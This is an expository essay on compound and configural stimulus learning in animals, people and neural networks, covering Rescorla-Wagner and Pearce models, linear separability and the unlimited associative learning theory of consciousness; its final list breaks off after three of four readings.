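# Configural and Compound Stimulus Learning in Deep Neural Networks

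## Conditioning, artificial networks and a proposed marker of consciousness

Compound stimulus learning is learning about two or more features that occur together, such as a colour and a sound. A bird stung by a wasp may afterwards avoid black-and-yellow buzzing insects but still eat black beetles, yellow caterpillars and buzzing flies. The bird has to learn the combination, because each feature is harmless on its own. Artificial neural networks, the learning programs behind most current AI, can also learn about combinations.

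Learning about combinations of stimuli plays a part in one theory of how consciousness evolved. Simona Ginsburg, of the Open University of Israel, and Eva Jablonka, of Tel Aviv University, argue that an animal is conscious if it can learn in an open-ended way about new combinations and build further learning on the result. They reason in part that an animal can learn about a combination as such only if it binds the features into one percept, as a person sees a blue box rather than blueness and boxness separately. Deep neural networks may learn about combinations through something like this kind of perception, or they may reach the same answers without it. Whether their success has any bearing on the theory depends on which of these is true.

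It is hard to tell from behaviour what a bird has learned about wasps. Chittka and Osorio (2007) describe 1935 experiments in which laboratory-reared birds at first attacked bees, wasps and their harmless mimics, then learned to reject them. After meeting a wasp, the birds refused even fairly crude mimics. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) tested wild great tits on a more controlled version of the problem. They put a mealworm under each lid carrying a printed fly and nothing under lids carrying a printed wasp. Flies made up 47% of the birds' early choices on the first day, which is about chance, and 88% after three weeks.

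A bird can avoid wasps very well, and so seem to recognise them, even if it has learned mostly about one feature. Taylor and colleagues trained chicks on a similar task and then varied colour, size, pattern and shape independently. The chicks' hesitation before attacking depended mainly on colour, with some effect of size and weaker effects of pattern and shape.

### Conditioning

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. The unconditioned stimulus produces a response without training, as when food makes a dog salivate. The conditioned stimulus is a cue, such as a buzzer, that comes to produce a response because the unconditioned stimulus has followed it. In instrumental conditioning, the animal learns that its own action, such as pressing a lever, has a certain outcome. Reinforcement is the food, shock or other significant event that follows the cue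 or action. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, point out that most real situations involve both kinds of conditioning, since an animal pressing a lever also learns about the lever.

Psychologists describe these experiments in shorthand. A+ means reinforcement follows stimulus A, A− means it does not, and AB is a compound of A and B presented together.

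In the early 1970s the Yale psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that learning depends on prediction error, not just on pairing a cue with food. Gluck (2007) describes prediction error as the difference between the unconditioned stimulus the animal expects and the one that occurs. Food after an unfamiliar buzzer surprises the animal, so the association between them grows a good deal. After many pairings the animal expects the food, so the surprise shrinks and learning levels off.

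The standard demonstration is blocking. An experimenter first pairs A with food until the animal fully expects food after A, then pairs the compound AB with food. When later tested with B alone, the animal responds only weakly, even though food followed B every time. It already expected food because of A, so there was no prediction error from which to learn about B. Bronfman and colleagues describe a neural counterpart, dopamine neurons in the mammalian midbrain that fire more when a reward is unexpected, do not change their firing when it is expected, and fall quiet when an expected reward fails to arrive.

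Blocking also shows that the cues in a compound contribute to one shared expectation, though theories of learning disagree about how.

On the elemental view, each part of the compound has its own associative strength, and the animal responds to the total. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* gives the rule in Rescorla and Wagner's model as V(AB) = V(A) + V(B), where V is associative strength. On the configural view, the animal can learn about the combination as a distinct stimulus whose meaning is not the sum of its parts' meanings. The difference matters when the same elements appear in several compounds with different outcomes, because each element is then ambiguous, as *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* explains. If a tone and a light each predict food, their sum should predict food more strongly, yet people and other animals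 can learn that the two together predict no food.

### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activity, which is a number, and each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Positive weights excite the receiving unit and negative weights inhibit it. The textbook chapter *Some Basic Principles of Neural Computation* explains that a unit multiplies each incoming activity by the connection's weight and adds the results to get its net input. An activation function then turns the net input into the unit's own activity. The simplest activation function is a threshold, which turns the unit on if its net input exceeds a set value and off otherwise.

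The stung bird can serve as an example. Suppose that three input units stand for black, yellow and buzzing, each with activity 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and that one output unit stands for "avoid". Its net input is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

where each a is an input activity and each w is its weight. Let every weight be 0.4 and the threshold 1. A black-and-yellow buzzing insect gives 1.2, and the output comes on. Any two of the features give only 0.8, and it stays off.

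So a single unit with only a separate weight for each feature and a threshold can behave exactly as the bird does. Avoiding only the full combination of features is therefore weak evidence of configural learning. Some other combinations make for stronger tests because no choice of weights and threshold produces the correct responses to them.

A network finds its weights by training. The delta rule, one of the oldest methods, compares the unit's output with a target and changes each weight by

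Δw = ε(t − a)x

where t is the target, a is the output, x is the activity arriving along that connection and ε is a small constant, the learning rate. If the three weights start at 0.2, a wasp gives a net input of 0.6 and the unit wrongly stays off. The error t − a is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.2 (and the threshold held fixed) each weight rises to 0.4, and the unit now gets it right. The quantity t − a is a prediction error, much like the one in conditioning. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* places Rescorla and Wagner's model in the same error-driven tradition.

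The delta rule is a case of gradient descent. The total squared error over all the training examples depends on the weights, so it can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. Gradient descent repeatedly finds the slope and moves the weights a small step downhill. With only one layer of weights, the landscape is a single smooth valley, so the method reaches the lowest error that such a network can achieve, although for some tasks that error is still above zero.

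Those tasks need a hidden layer, a set of units between the input and the output. The output unit then works from the responses of the hidden units, which can learn to respond to combinations of the features that the designer supplied. Hidden units are difficult to train because the designer can give a target for the output but not for them. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in 1986, solves this by passing the output error backwards. Each hidden unit receives a share of the error in proportion to the weight that connects it to the output, and the weights leading into it then change much as they would under the delta rule.

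Backpropagation depends on how a small change in net input alters a unit's activity, so it does not work with an abrupt threshold. Earlier networks mostly used a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−net). A common later choice is the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for a negative net input and leaves a positive one unchanged. The error function of a network with hidden units can also have several local minima, so gradient descent may fail to find a solution that the network could compute.

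A network is deep when it has many such layers, all of them trained. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, has 50. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) note in *Deep Learning for AI* that deep networks often handle new examples better than shallow ones with the same number of adjustable weights. They believe this is because each layer combines the features of the layer below in many different ways to make more abstract ones. If so, depth is useful mainly for combining features, but this does not show that a deep network represents which features belong to the same object.

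### Unlimited associative learning

*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) describes how Ginsburg and Jablonka modelled their theory of consciousness on research into the origin of life. There is no agreement on exactly what life is, but there is rough agreement on a list of capacities that are jointly enough for it: maintaining a boundary, metabolism, stability, information storage, internal regulation, growth, reproduction and death. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single property that requires systems with all of these capacities. He proposed unlimited heredity, the capacity to produce lineages that vary in open-ended ways, as DNA allows. Someone who finds unlimited heredity can then infer life without first defining it.

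Viruses seem to be a counterexample, since they have open-ended heredity but lack many of the listed features. Birch and colleagues reply that viruses depend on living hosts, and that the claim concerns the original, evolved form of the property and allows derived forms. They answer the case of AI in the same way.

They call a property of this kind a transition marker: evidence of it is evidence that an evolutionary transition has gone to completion. For the transition to consciousness, they propose unlimited associative learning, or UAL, as the marker. It is meant as the counterpart of unlimited heredity within one lifetime. An animal with UAL could form so many different associations that it would never come close to exhausting them. Birch and colleagues list five features that separate it from more limited learning:

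1. Compound stimuli. The conditioned stimulus can be a pattern of distinguishable features, in one sense or several. Their example is a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular odour.
2. Novel stimuli. The stimulus can be new to the animal, with no built-in reflex attached to it and no history of reinforcement.
3. Second-order conditioning. A cue that the animal has already learned about can support learning about a further cue, and so on into long chains.
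4. Trace conditioning. The animal can learn even when the cue has ended before the unconditioned stimulus begins.
5. Flexible value. The animal can quickly revise how good or bad a stimulus or action is when circumstances change.

The list has changed over the years, though learning about compounds comes first in every version. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues gave three conditions: compound stimuli or actions, novelty and second-order conditioning. Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, formally listed the same three, though Birch and colleagues note that it also treated the other two as essential. In *Consciousness* (2025), Jablonka and Ginsburg regroup the material into four learning capacities.

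Birch and colleagues argue that the features depend on each other in realistic conditions. To compare two patterns, for instance, an animal has to hold one in memory while it examines the other, and that memory also helps it to bridge a gap in time. This claim is about animals in their environments. The features do not logically imply one another, so an engineer might be able to build a system with only one of them.

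Birch and colleagues link UAL to consciousness through a second list, of eight hallmarks that they expect most researchers to accept as jointly sufficient for being a conscious subject. For each hallmark, they give a short reason why UAL would need at least a basic form of it.

| Hallmark | What it involves | Why UAL would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility | Perception, memory and evaluation share information | To integrate information from several senses |
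| Binding and differentiation | Perceiving a blue box, beyond blueness and boxness | To construct compound stimuli |
| Selective attention | Some stimuli stand out and others recede | To pick the compound out from its background |
| Intentionality | Representing the world and the body | To store links between stimuli |
| Integration over time | Holding information beyond the present instant | To learn chains of associations |
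| Evaluation | Treating things as good or bad | To learn from reinforcement |
| Agency and embodiment | Selecting actions and having a body to carry them out | To learn about actions |
| Self/other distinction | Telling the effects of one's own movement from outside events | To learn about the world without mixing the two up |

The argument is that UAL requires the hallmarks and the hallmarks suffice for consciousness, so an animal with UAL is conscious. "Suffice" here means suffice in living organisms, given the actual laws of nature, so an imagined creature with all eight hallmarks and no experience is not a counterexample.

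Both steps can be challenged. Higher-order theorists reject the second because they hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. Birch and colleagues accept that their framework is incompatible with this view, but argue that its supporters have not shown such self-representation to be necessary. The first step depends on the reasons in the table's right-hand column, each a plausibility argument of about a sentence. The argument about binding matters most for neural networks. If a system can learn about compounds without binding features into one percept, compound learning alone is poor evidence of binding, at least outside animals.

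The presence of unlimited associative learning (UAL) would support a claim that an animal is conscious, but its absence would not show that the animal lacks consciousness, since a simpler form of experience might exist without this kind of learning. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues described their characteristics of minimal consciousness as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The 2020 argument relies only on their joint sufficiency.

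Based on the evidence so far, Birch and colleagues conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have UAL. Even for rats and pigeons the evidence is piecemeal, because experimenters have tested the features of UAL separately and, as far as Birch and colleagues know, have never tested second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli. They also conjecture, very tentatively, that sea slugs lack UAL, but even firm evidence that they do would not settle whether sea slugs feel anything.

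## Why adding up the parts can fail, and how animals might succeed

A single unit with one weight per feature can reproduce the stung bird's behavior because each extra wasp-like feature pushes the response in the same direction. Adding fails when two cues together should produce a weaker response than either alone, as with the tone and light that each predict food only when presented alone. This task is called negative patterning (A+, B+, AB−). Many species can learn it, though often slowly. The rats in *When is the Rat Retrosplenial Cortex Required for Stimulus Integration?* improved gradually over 24 training sessions.

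### What the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts

Rescorla and Wagner's model includes a rule for how associative strengths change from trial to trial. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, their program for simulating theories of conditioning, describe it as the baseline against which psychologists compare other models. For a cue A that is present on a trial, the rule is

ΔV(A) = αβ(λ − ΣV)

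ΔV(A) is the change in A's associative strength. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, which is positive when food arrives and zero when it does not. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. α and β together set the speed of learning, where α depends on how noticeable the cue is and β depends on the outcome.

Suppose λ is 1 and αβ is 0.5. The first A+ trial raises V(A) from 0 to 0.5, the second to 0.75, and the third to 0.875, and further trials bring it closer to 1. Separate B+ trials do the same for V(B). When the two cues first appear together, their strengths add up to nearly 2, so the model predicts a stronger response to AB than to A or B alone. Psychologists call this effect summation, and animals show it in some experiments but not others.

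In negative patterning, no food follows AB, so AB trials lower both strengths while A and B trials raise them. If the three kinds of trial are equally common and learning is slow, the strengths settle where these changes cancel. For a strength v shared by both cues, (1 − v) + (0 − 2v) = 0, so v is 1/3. The response is then 1/3 to A or B alone and 2/3 to AB. Different learning rates for food and no food would change these values, but the compound would still get twice the response of either part, whereas the animal has to respond less to the compound than to either part.

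### Tasks that defeat a weighted sum

Some other way of choosing the strengths might seem able to rescue the model, but a short proof rules this out. It concerns exclusive or (XOR), the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is present. Suppose that a unit adds a weight w(A) when A is present and w(B) when B is present, and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold θ. To compute XOR, it has to meet four conditions:

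- With neither cue it stays off, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With A alone it turns on, so w(A) > θ.
- With B alone it turns on, so w(B) > θ.
- With both cues it stays off, so w(A) + w(B) ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w(A) + w(B) > 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least θ, so w(A) + w(B) > θ, which contradicts the last condition. A task is called linearly separable if a weighted sum and a single threshold can solve it, so XOR is not linearly separable.

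The proof depends on the case with neither cue, which is not one of the three kinds of trial in negative patterning. Without that case, the threshold θ can be negative. Weights of −1 and −1 with a threshold of −1.5 then solve the task, since one cue gives −1, which is above the threshold, and two give −2, which is below it. An animal could do something similar with its context, meaning the chamber and everything else that stays the same from trial to trial. If the context has a strength of 2 and each cue has a strength of −1, then A and B each give 1 and AB gives 0. The animal would expect food from the context alone, and each cue would lower that expectation.

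An animal that used this solution would respond most when neither cue was on. In practice it would soon learn not to, because it spends long intervals between trials in the chamber without food, as George (2018) notes in *Stimulus similarity affects patterning discrimination learning*. These intervals supply the fourth case, in which the context appears alone and there is no reward. Negative patterning is equivalent to XOR only if this case counts as part of the task. An artificial network trained only on A, B and AB has no such intervals, so a single unit can solve the task.

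Positive patterning reverses the outcomes (A−, B−, AB+). It is linearly separable, although it sounds just as configural because only the combination earns food. If each cue has a weight of 0.6 and the threshold is 1, either cue alone falls short, but the two together give 1.2. The stung bird's problem has the same structure, with three features instead of two.

The biconditional discrimination is a cleaner test than either kind of patterning. It has four cues in four pairs: AC+, BD+, AD−, BC−. Each cue appears in one rewarded pair and one unrewarded pair, so no cue is informative alone. If strengths simply add, then

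V(AC) + V(BD) = V(A) + V(B) + V(C) + V(D) = V(AD) + V(BC)

To respond only to the rewarded pairs, the animal would need AC and BD to each exceed the threshold, so their total would be above 2θ. AD and BC would each have to stay at or below the threshold, so their total would be at most 2θ. This is impossible because the two totals are equal. The proof does not need an empty trial, and the context cannot help because it adds the same amount to all four pairs. The animal also cannot succeed by counting the cues, since there are always two.

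Rabbits can nevertheless learn the biconditional discrimination. *The representation of stimulus conjunction in theories of associative learning* (George, 2020) describes a 1975 experiment in which Saavedra gave rabbits a shock near the eye after AC and BD but not after AD and BC. The rabbits learned to respond to the shocked pairs but not to the others. People and rats both find this discrimination harder than negative patterning, according to *The arguments of associations* (Harris, 2010).

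The proof applies only if the cues stay physically separate. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* points out a flaw in the first attempt to train rats on a visual biconditional task. The experimenters drew the shapes on top of each other, which created new features where the lines crossed. A rat could have learned about these crossings as ordinary visual features, without combining the shapes.

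### Theories of how animals succeed

One solution is to keep adding up the parts but include an extra cue that only the compound produces. The psychologist Kenneth Spence suggested such a cue in 1952, and Wagner and Rescorla later built this "unique cue" into their model.

The unique cue, X, is present when A and B occur together and absent when either occurs alone. Suppose A and B have each reached a strength of 1, X starts at 0 and αβ is 0.1. On the first AB trial the animal expects 2 and gets nothing, so all three strengths fall by 0.2. Later trials with A alone and B alone bring A and B back up to 1. X is absent from these trials, so it stays at −0.2, and the next AB trial lowers it further. The strengths eventually settle at λ for A, λ for B and −2λ for X. A or B alone then gives λ, and the compound gives λ + λ − 2λ = 0.

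The biconditional discrimination needs four unique cues, one for each pair. A, B, C and D each end up with a strength of 0.2 if λ is 1, every strength starts at zero and all the cues are equally noticeable. The unique cues reach 0.6 for the rewarded pairs and −0.4 for the unrewarded pairs. The total is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1 for a rewarded pair and 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0 for an unrewarded pair.

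Unique cues are easy to add to a model, and Fixman and colleagues offer them as an option with all five theories in their simulator. But a model with one unit for each feature and one for each possible combination needs 31 units for five features and more than a million for 20. *A Configural-Cue Network Model of Animal and Human Associative Learning* describes a network by the psychologists Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower that adds unique cues only for pairs of features, so 20 features need 190 extra cues. The network has one layer of weights and learns by Rescorla and Wagner's rule. It reproduced several findings on how people learn categories, as well as results from animals.

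Some discriminations require a unique cue for three stimuli together, as well as for each pair. Suppose that food follows A, B, C and the triple ABC, but not AB, AC or BC, and that the context alone has no strength. Each single cue needs a strength of 1, so each pair needs a unique cue with a strength of −2. The triple then gives 3 − 6 = −3 instead of 1, and only a unique cue for the triple, with a strength of 4, can make up the difference. Pearce, Esber and colleagues (2008), in *The nature of discrimination learning in pigeons*, gave pigeons this task. George reports that the pigeons solved it when the stimuli were groups of red, green and blue dots, but failed when the stimuli were three white circles that differed only in position.

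John Pearce, of Cardiff University, had proposed a more radical theory in 1987. In his configural theory, the animal forms a unit for each whole pattern it meets, whether that is A alone or AB, and only these units have associative strengths. A pattern fully activates its own unit and partly activates the units of similar patterns. The similarity of patterns i and j is

S = N(c)² / (N(i) × N(j))

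where N(c) is the number of cues they share, and N(i) and N(j) are the numbers of cues in each. A and AB share one cue, so their similarity is 1² / (1 × 2) = 0.5. A and B share none, so theirs is 0.

On each trial, only the fully active unit changes its strength, but partly active units also contribute to the response. In negative patterning, the units for A and B end at 2λ and the unit for AB ends at −2λ. When A appears, its own unit gives 2λ and the AB unit gives half of −2λ, for a total of λ. When AB appears, its own unit gives −2λ and the other two give λ each, for a total of 0. The biconditional discrimination works the same way. Pairs that share a cue have a similarity of 0.25, and the responses are correct when the strengths are 4λ/3 for the rewarded pairs and −2λ/3 for the others.

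Pearce's theory and the unique-cue theory make different predictions for a compound the animal has never encountered. After A+ and B+ training, the unique-cue theory adds the strengths of A and B to predict 2λ for AB, while Pearce's theory predicts a total of λ, half from each unit. Soto, Vogel and colleagues, in *Generality of the summation effect in human causal learning*, describe this comparison as a simple way to tell the two approaches apart.

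In other theories, responses still come from adding up elements, but a compound changes which elements are active. Wagner's replaced-elements theory treats each stimulus as a collection of small elements. Some of A's elements are active whenever A is present, some only when A appears without B, and some only when A appears with B. Adding B replaces a fraction r of A's active elements with the same number of new ones. Suppose r is 0.5 and λ is 1. After negative patterning, the elements active only when A is alone have a total strength of 2/3, those always active with A have 1/3, and those active only in the compound have −1/3. A alone gives 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. In the compound, A contributes 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, and so does B.

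The fraction r also controls summation. After separate training with A and B, the theory predicts 2(1 − r)λ for the new compound AB, which is 1.6λ when r is 0.2 but only λ when r is 0.5. Wagner proposed that r is larger for stimuli from the same sense because they interfere with each other more. The theory can therefore behave like Rescorla and Wagner's or more like Pearce's, depending on the stimuli.

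George describes some evidence for replacement from Brandon, Vogel and Wagner, who conditioned rabbits with A, AB or ABC and then tested them with all three. Adding a new cue weakened the response by 16% in rabbits trained with A and by 18% in those trained with AB, as expected if a new cue replaces a fixed fraction of elements. Removing a cue weakened it more. Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts that a new cue will not weaken the response, and Pearce's predicts that adding and removing a cue will have equal effects. But other laboratories have found equal effects in similar experiments, so the result does little to decide between these accounts.

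Ian McLaren and Nicholas Mackintosh's theory produces elements that respond to combinations without assuming them in advance. In their theory, an element's activity follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose that A and B share a faint feature, and that each provides 0.6 of the input needed to activate the corresponding element. The element is almost inactive when either cue is alone and becomes active when both are present. It therefore functions as a unique cue for the combination, although the theory doesn't label it as one. Adding the inputs from A and B is also how positive patterning was solved, so a unit that can solve positive patterning can supply the cue missing from negative patterning. Artificial networks with a hidden layer can learn units of this kind.

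Their theory can also use strong shared features. If A alone fully activates a shared element, adding B does not change that element's activation. Harris gives the resulting solution, in which the shared elements have a total strength of 2λ and each cue's unique elements have a total strength of −λ. A alone gives 2λ − λ = λ, and AB gives 2λ − λ − λ = 0. These numbers match the solution that relied on the context, but here the shared elements are inactive when neither cue is present, so the animal does not respond to the empty chamber.

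Harris proposed a theory based on attention, which can boost only a limited number of elements. Some of A's elements get the boost when A is alone but lose it when B competes with them, so they are most active on rewarded trials and gain most of the strength. He cites an experiment in which Robert Polewan trained rabbits to blink at different times after a light and a tone. When the two came on together, the rabbits' blinks had a single peak near the usual time for the tone, as if they had ignored the light. The theory handles the biconditional discrimination less easily, because every compound in that task has two cues. Solving the task depends on one cue competing harder for attention than another, and learning is slow, which fits the difficulty rats and people have with it.

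Harris's main argument is that solving negative patterning or a biconditional discrimination does not prove that an animal has configural representations, contrary to common belief. He argues that losing elements in a compound can make these discriminations solvable just as well as gaining them can.

A mathematical result from Aguirre (2026), in *Asymptotic values of solutions to a periodic linear difference equation*, makes the difficulty more general. It applies to theories in which a table of numbers gives the effect of learning about one stimulus on the response to another. If strengths simply add, each number is the count of shared cues:

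| | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **AB** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom row is the sum of the other two, so the response to AB is always the sum of the responses to A and B. A unique cue changes the 2 in the bottom-right corner to 3, which breaks this dependence. In Pearce's theory, the corner is 1 and the numbers linking AB to A and B are 0.5. In Wagner's theory, the corner stays at 2 and the linking numbers become 1 − r, so any replacement breaks the dependence.

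Aguirre proved that a theory of this type will solve a discrimination if no row of its table is a weighted combination of the others. After enough training, it predicts λ for every rewarded stimulus and 0 for every unrewarded one, as does any other theory that meets the condition. The proof assumes that trials repeat in a fixed order, whereas experimenters often randomise them. But it suggests looking for differences between these theories in the course of learning, or in responses to stimuli that the animal has not trained on.

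### Experiments that separate the theories

An extended form of negative patterning lets researchers compare theories while the animal is still learning. Reinforcement follows three cues alone and in pairs but not all together (A+, B+, C+, AB+, AC+, BC+, ABC−). If strengths add, animals should respond more to the pairs than to the single cues during training. Pearce's theory predicts the opposite, because a pair is more similar to the unrewarded triple (2/3) than a single cue is (1/3). A companion test trains some animals only on single cues and others only on pairs, then presents ABC to all of them for the first time.

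Pearce, Edward Redhead and others ran both tests on pigeons, which learned to peck at coloured shapes shown before food. Myers, Vogel and colleagues (2001) got the opposite results in *A comparison of the Rescorla-Wagner and Pearce models*, when they repeated the tests with rabbits that learned to blink, using a sound, a light and a touch as the cues.

| Test | If strengths add | In Pearce's theory | Pigeons | Rabbits |
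|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended negative patterning | More response to pairs | More response to single cues | Single cues | Pairs |
| ABC after training with single cues | 3λ | λ | Weaker response | Stronger response |
| ABC after training with pairs | 1.5λ | 1.33λ | Stronger response | Weaker response |

Besides being a different species from the rabbits, the pigeons were given only visual cues, which may have interfered with each other more than the rabbits' cues did. In *The effects of using stimuli from three different dimensions on autoshaping*, Pearce and George (2002) tested pigeons with cues that differed from each other along three dimensions. The birds still learned to tell the single cues from the triple more readily than they learned to tell the pairs from the triple, as Pearce's theory predicts. These cues were also all visual, so the experiment doesn't show whether cues from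 different senses would have changed the result.

The experimenters also restrained the rabbits, which may have made the context hard to ignore. If Pearce's theory includes a noticeable context, it predicts 1.5λ for the new triple after single cues and 1.29λ after pairs, which is consistent with the rabbits' results. Including the context still cannot explain the rabbits' results on extended negative patterning. Wagner's theory, in turn, cannot reproduce the pigeons' results on that task with any value of r.

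George proposed a compromise in 2020. The model has a unit for each cue and each combination, and when cues interact, activity moves from the units for the parts to the unit for the combination. It matches the pigeon results with a moderate amount of interaction and the rabbit results with less, though only early in training for the rabbits. Nobody has tested whether rabbits would switch to the pigeons' pattern with more training. Because the amount of interaction is adjustable, the model can fit many results, so its success is only modest evidence that animals work this way.

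Similarity does not explain the conflict in any simple way either. In four experiments with people, George used only visual stimuli and varied how much they resembled each other. One task was A+, BC+, ABC−, together with a mirror-image task on other stimuli, which kept people from responding only to the number of stimuli on the screen. With dissimilar stimuli, people were better at telling apart patterns that shared few stimuli, as Pearce's theory predicts. With similar stimuli, this advantage disappeared, and the results fitted elemental theories better. This is the opposite of what should happen if similar stimuli push learners towards configural learning, which is one proposed explanation of the pigeon and rabbit results.

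Experimenters can also test whether an animal has learned a combination without training it to discriminate between stimuli. Lin, Dumigan and colleagues (2017), in *Mediated configural learning in rats*, showed 16 rats two pairs, AX and BY, each combining a light (A or B) with a sound (X or Y). The rats then heard X alone and Y alone, and received a shock 40 seconds after each. Although A and B had been treated alike, as had X and Y, the rats showed more fear of the original pairs than of the new pairs AY and BX.

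Familiarity alone does not seem to explain the result. In an earlier experiment with eight rats, shock followed X but not Y, and the rats were no more afraid of the familiar BY than of the unfamiliar AY. Lin and colleagues conclude that X brought back a memory of the whole pair AX, and that this memory became associated with the shock. This is better evidence that a rat remembers which stimuli went together than success at negative patterning is. But it does not show whether the memory is a unit for the whole pair, as in Pearce's theory, or a unique cue alongside units for the parts.

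### People change how they treat a compound

*Stimulus coding in human associative learning* (Melchers, Shanks and Lachnit, 2008) reviews evidence that people shift between learning about parts and learning about wholes, depending on the task, the instructions and what they have just been doing. This suggests that all the theories above are wrong to assume that a given learner treats a given set of stimuli in only one way.

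In an experiment by Williams and Braker, people predicted whether a machine would work from which lamps were lit. One group first trained on C+, D+, E−, CD+, DE−, which can be solved by adding up the parts. For the other group, the outcomes of the pairs were swapped (CD−, DE+), so adding could not solve the problem. Both groups then successfully learned AX+, BX−, which can be solved either by learning that A is a good sign and B a bad one, or by learning each pair as a whole. When A and B later appeared alone, the first group expected the machine to work more often with A than with B, while the second group guessed.

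The guessing might mean only that the harder training had confused people, so Melchers and colleagues used negative patterning as the later task. People whose earlier training had encouraged configural learning did well, while those whose training had encouraged elemental learning had considerable difficulty. General confusion would have hurt the configural group too. The other group's preference for A in Williams and Braker's experiment is harder to interpret. It looks elemental, but Pearce's theory also predicts it, because A resembles the rewarded pair AX.

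A small change in a training task can affect whether people later treat stimuli configurally. A weighted sum cannot solve the task A−, AB+, C+, CB−, because B would have to raise the total when it joins A and lower it when it joins C. Swapping the outcomes of A and C makes the task solvable by adding. Melchers and colleagues found that people trained on the first version treated a later problem with new stimuli configurally, while people trained on the second did not.

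Individuals also differ. Byrom and Murphy (2014), in *Sampling Capacity Underlies Individual Differences in Human Associative Learning*, found that people who tended to take in a visual scene as a whole did better at a form of negative patterning. People trained to look at things this way also performed well. Time matters too. In *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time*, people given extended negative patterning predicted a medical symptom more often after pairs of cues than after single cues, as if they were adding. George notes that when people have to respond quickly, the results fit Pearce's theory instead.

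Some people appear to solve patterning tasks in another way, by learning a rule. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* describes an experiment in which David Shanks and Richard Darby trained people on several positive and negative patterning problems at once, leaving some of them incomplete. People saw I+ and J+, for instance, but never IJ. Adding the strengths of I and J would lead them to expect the outcome after IJ, yet some people predicted that it would not occur. They had apparently learned that a pair has the opposite outcome to its members, and applied this rule to IJ. So success at a nonlinear task shows that a learner has done more than add fixed strengths for the parts, but it does not show how the learner represents the compound.

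## What the compound-stimulus criterion demands

Success at negative patterning does not show how an animal represents a compound, but the UAL theory depends on that representation, because compound learning is its evidence for binding. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as learning about a compound, which the papers setting out the theory have described in several ways since 2016.

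### How the wording has changed

The earliest version of the criterion, from Bronfman and colleagues in 2016, is the strictest. They wrote that the features must be "learned only as a whole, rather than separately". An animal that has learned that a certain combination of colour, shape, texture and smell means food should respond to that combination, but not to the shape alone, or even to the same features in a different spatial or temporal arrangement. They apply the same standard to actions, where the animal has to learn a particular sequence of movements. They exclude the roundworm *C. elegans* because nobody has shown that it does more than link each feature of a compound to the outcome separately.

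*Consciousness as we know it*, a set of slides by Jablonka, Ginsburg and Bronfman that draws on the 2016 paper, describes the features as "fused" and learned as a conjunction, but no longer mentions rearrangements. The definitions in Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book are looser still. One, quoted in Browning and Veit's *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness* (2021), defines UAL as open-ended learning that lets an organism attach motivational value to a compound stimulus or action and build further learning on it. In the book's fuller list, reported in Birch's *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (2019), the conditioned stimulus can be a compound of discriminable features from one sense or several. Neither definition excludes an animal that responds to the parts.

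In 2020, Birch and colleagues added that the features are "arranged in a pattern". This suggests that arrangement matters, though they do not require the animal to reject other arrangements. They also expect animals to complete patterns, responding to part of a familiar pattern as if it were the whole. An animal that has learned the vibrations of an approaching predator may flee when it feels only some of them, so it will sometimes flee from harmless passers-by. The 2016 wording rules out such responses to parts. Bronfman and colleagues had already included pattern completion in their account of memory, so the conflict is not entirely new.

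More recent versions of the criterion require an animal to learn to tell patterns apart. In *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, Zacks and Jablonka (2023) specify that the patterns must be new, multi-featured and differently organised. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) repeat this and add that the stimuli are unified. They also write that a conscious animal perceives objects as wholes while still discerning the parts, so that an apple is red, round, smooth and fragrant. They list this as a characteristic of consciousness rather than as part of the learning criterion, but they hold that the learning requires it.

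So the 2016 version rules out responding to the parts, while under the 2025 version the parts should remain available. The two are compatible if perceiving a part is different from responding to it. A bird can see that a beetle is black without avoiding it. An experimenter would then have to test whether an animal can respond only to the whole pattern and whether it can still perceive the parts. After an animal had learned to respond only to a whole pattern, for example, the experimenter could make colour alone predict food and measure how quickly the animal learned this. An animal that stored each combination as an indivisible unit might pass the original test but find the new problem hard.

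An animal's response to the parts of a compound is a poor guide to configural learning. Suppose food follows the compound AB until the response reaches its maximum, λ, and the animal never encounters A or B alone during training. Rescorla and Wagner's purely elemental model divides the associative strength between the two cues, so A alone gives λ/2 if they are equally noticeable. Pearce's purely configural theory assigns all the strength to a unit for the whole pattern, but A is half similar to AB, so A alone also gives λ/2. The experimenter can weaken the response to the parts by presenting A and B separately without food, but this turns the task into positive patterning, which a weighted sum can solve.

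### Four readings of the criterion

These wordings fit at least four requirements, which run from weak to strong:

- Compound cue: a stimulus with several features can serve as a conditioned stimulus.
- Non-additive discrimination: the animal can solve a problem that no sum of the parts can solve.
- Arrangement: the animal can tell apart the same features when they are arranged differently.
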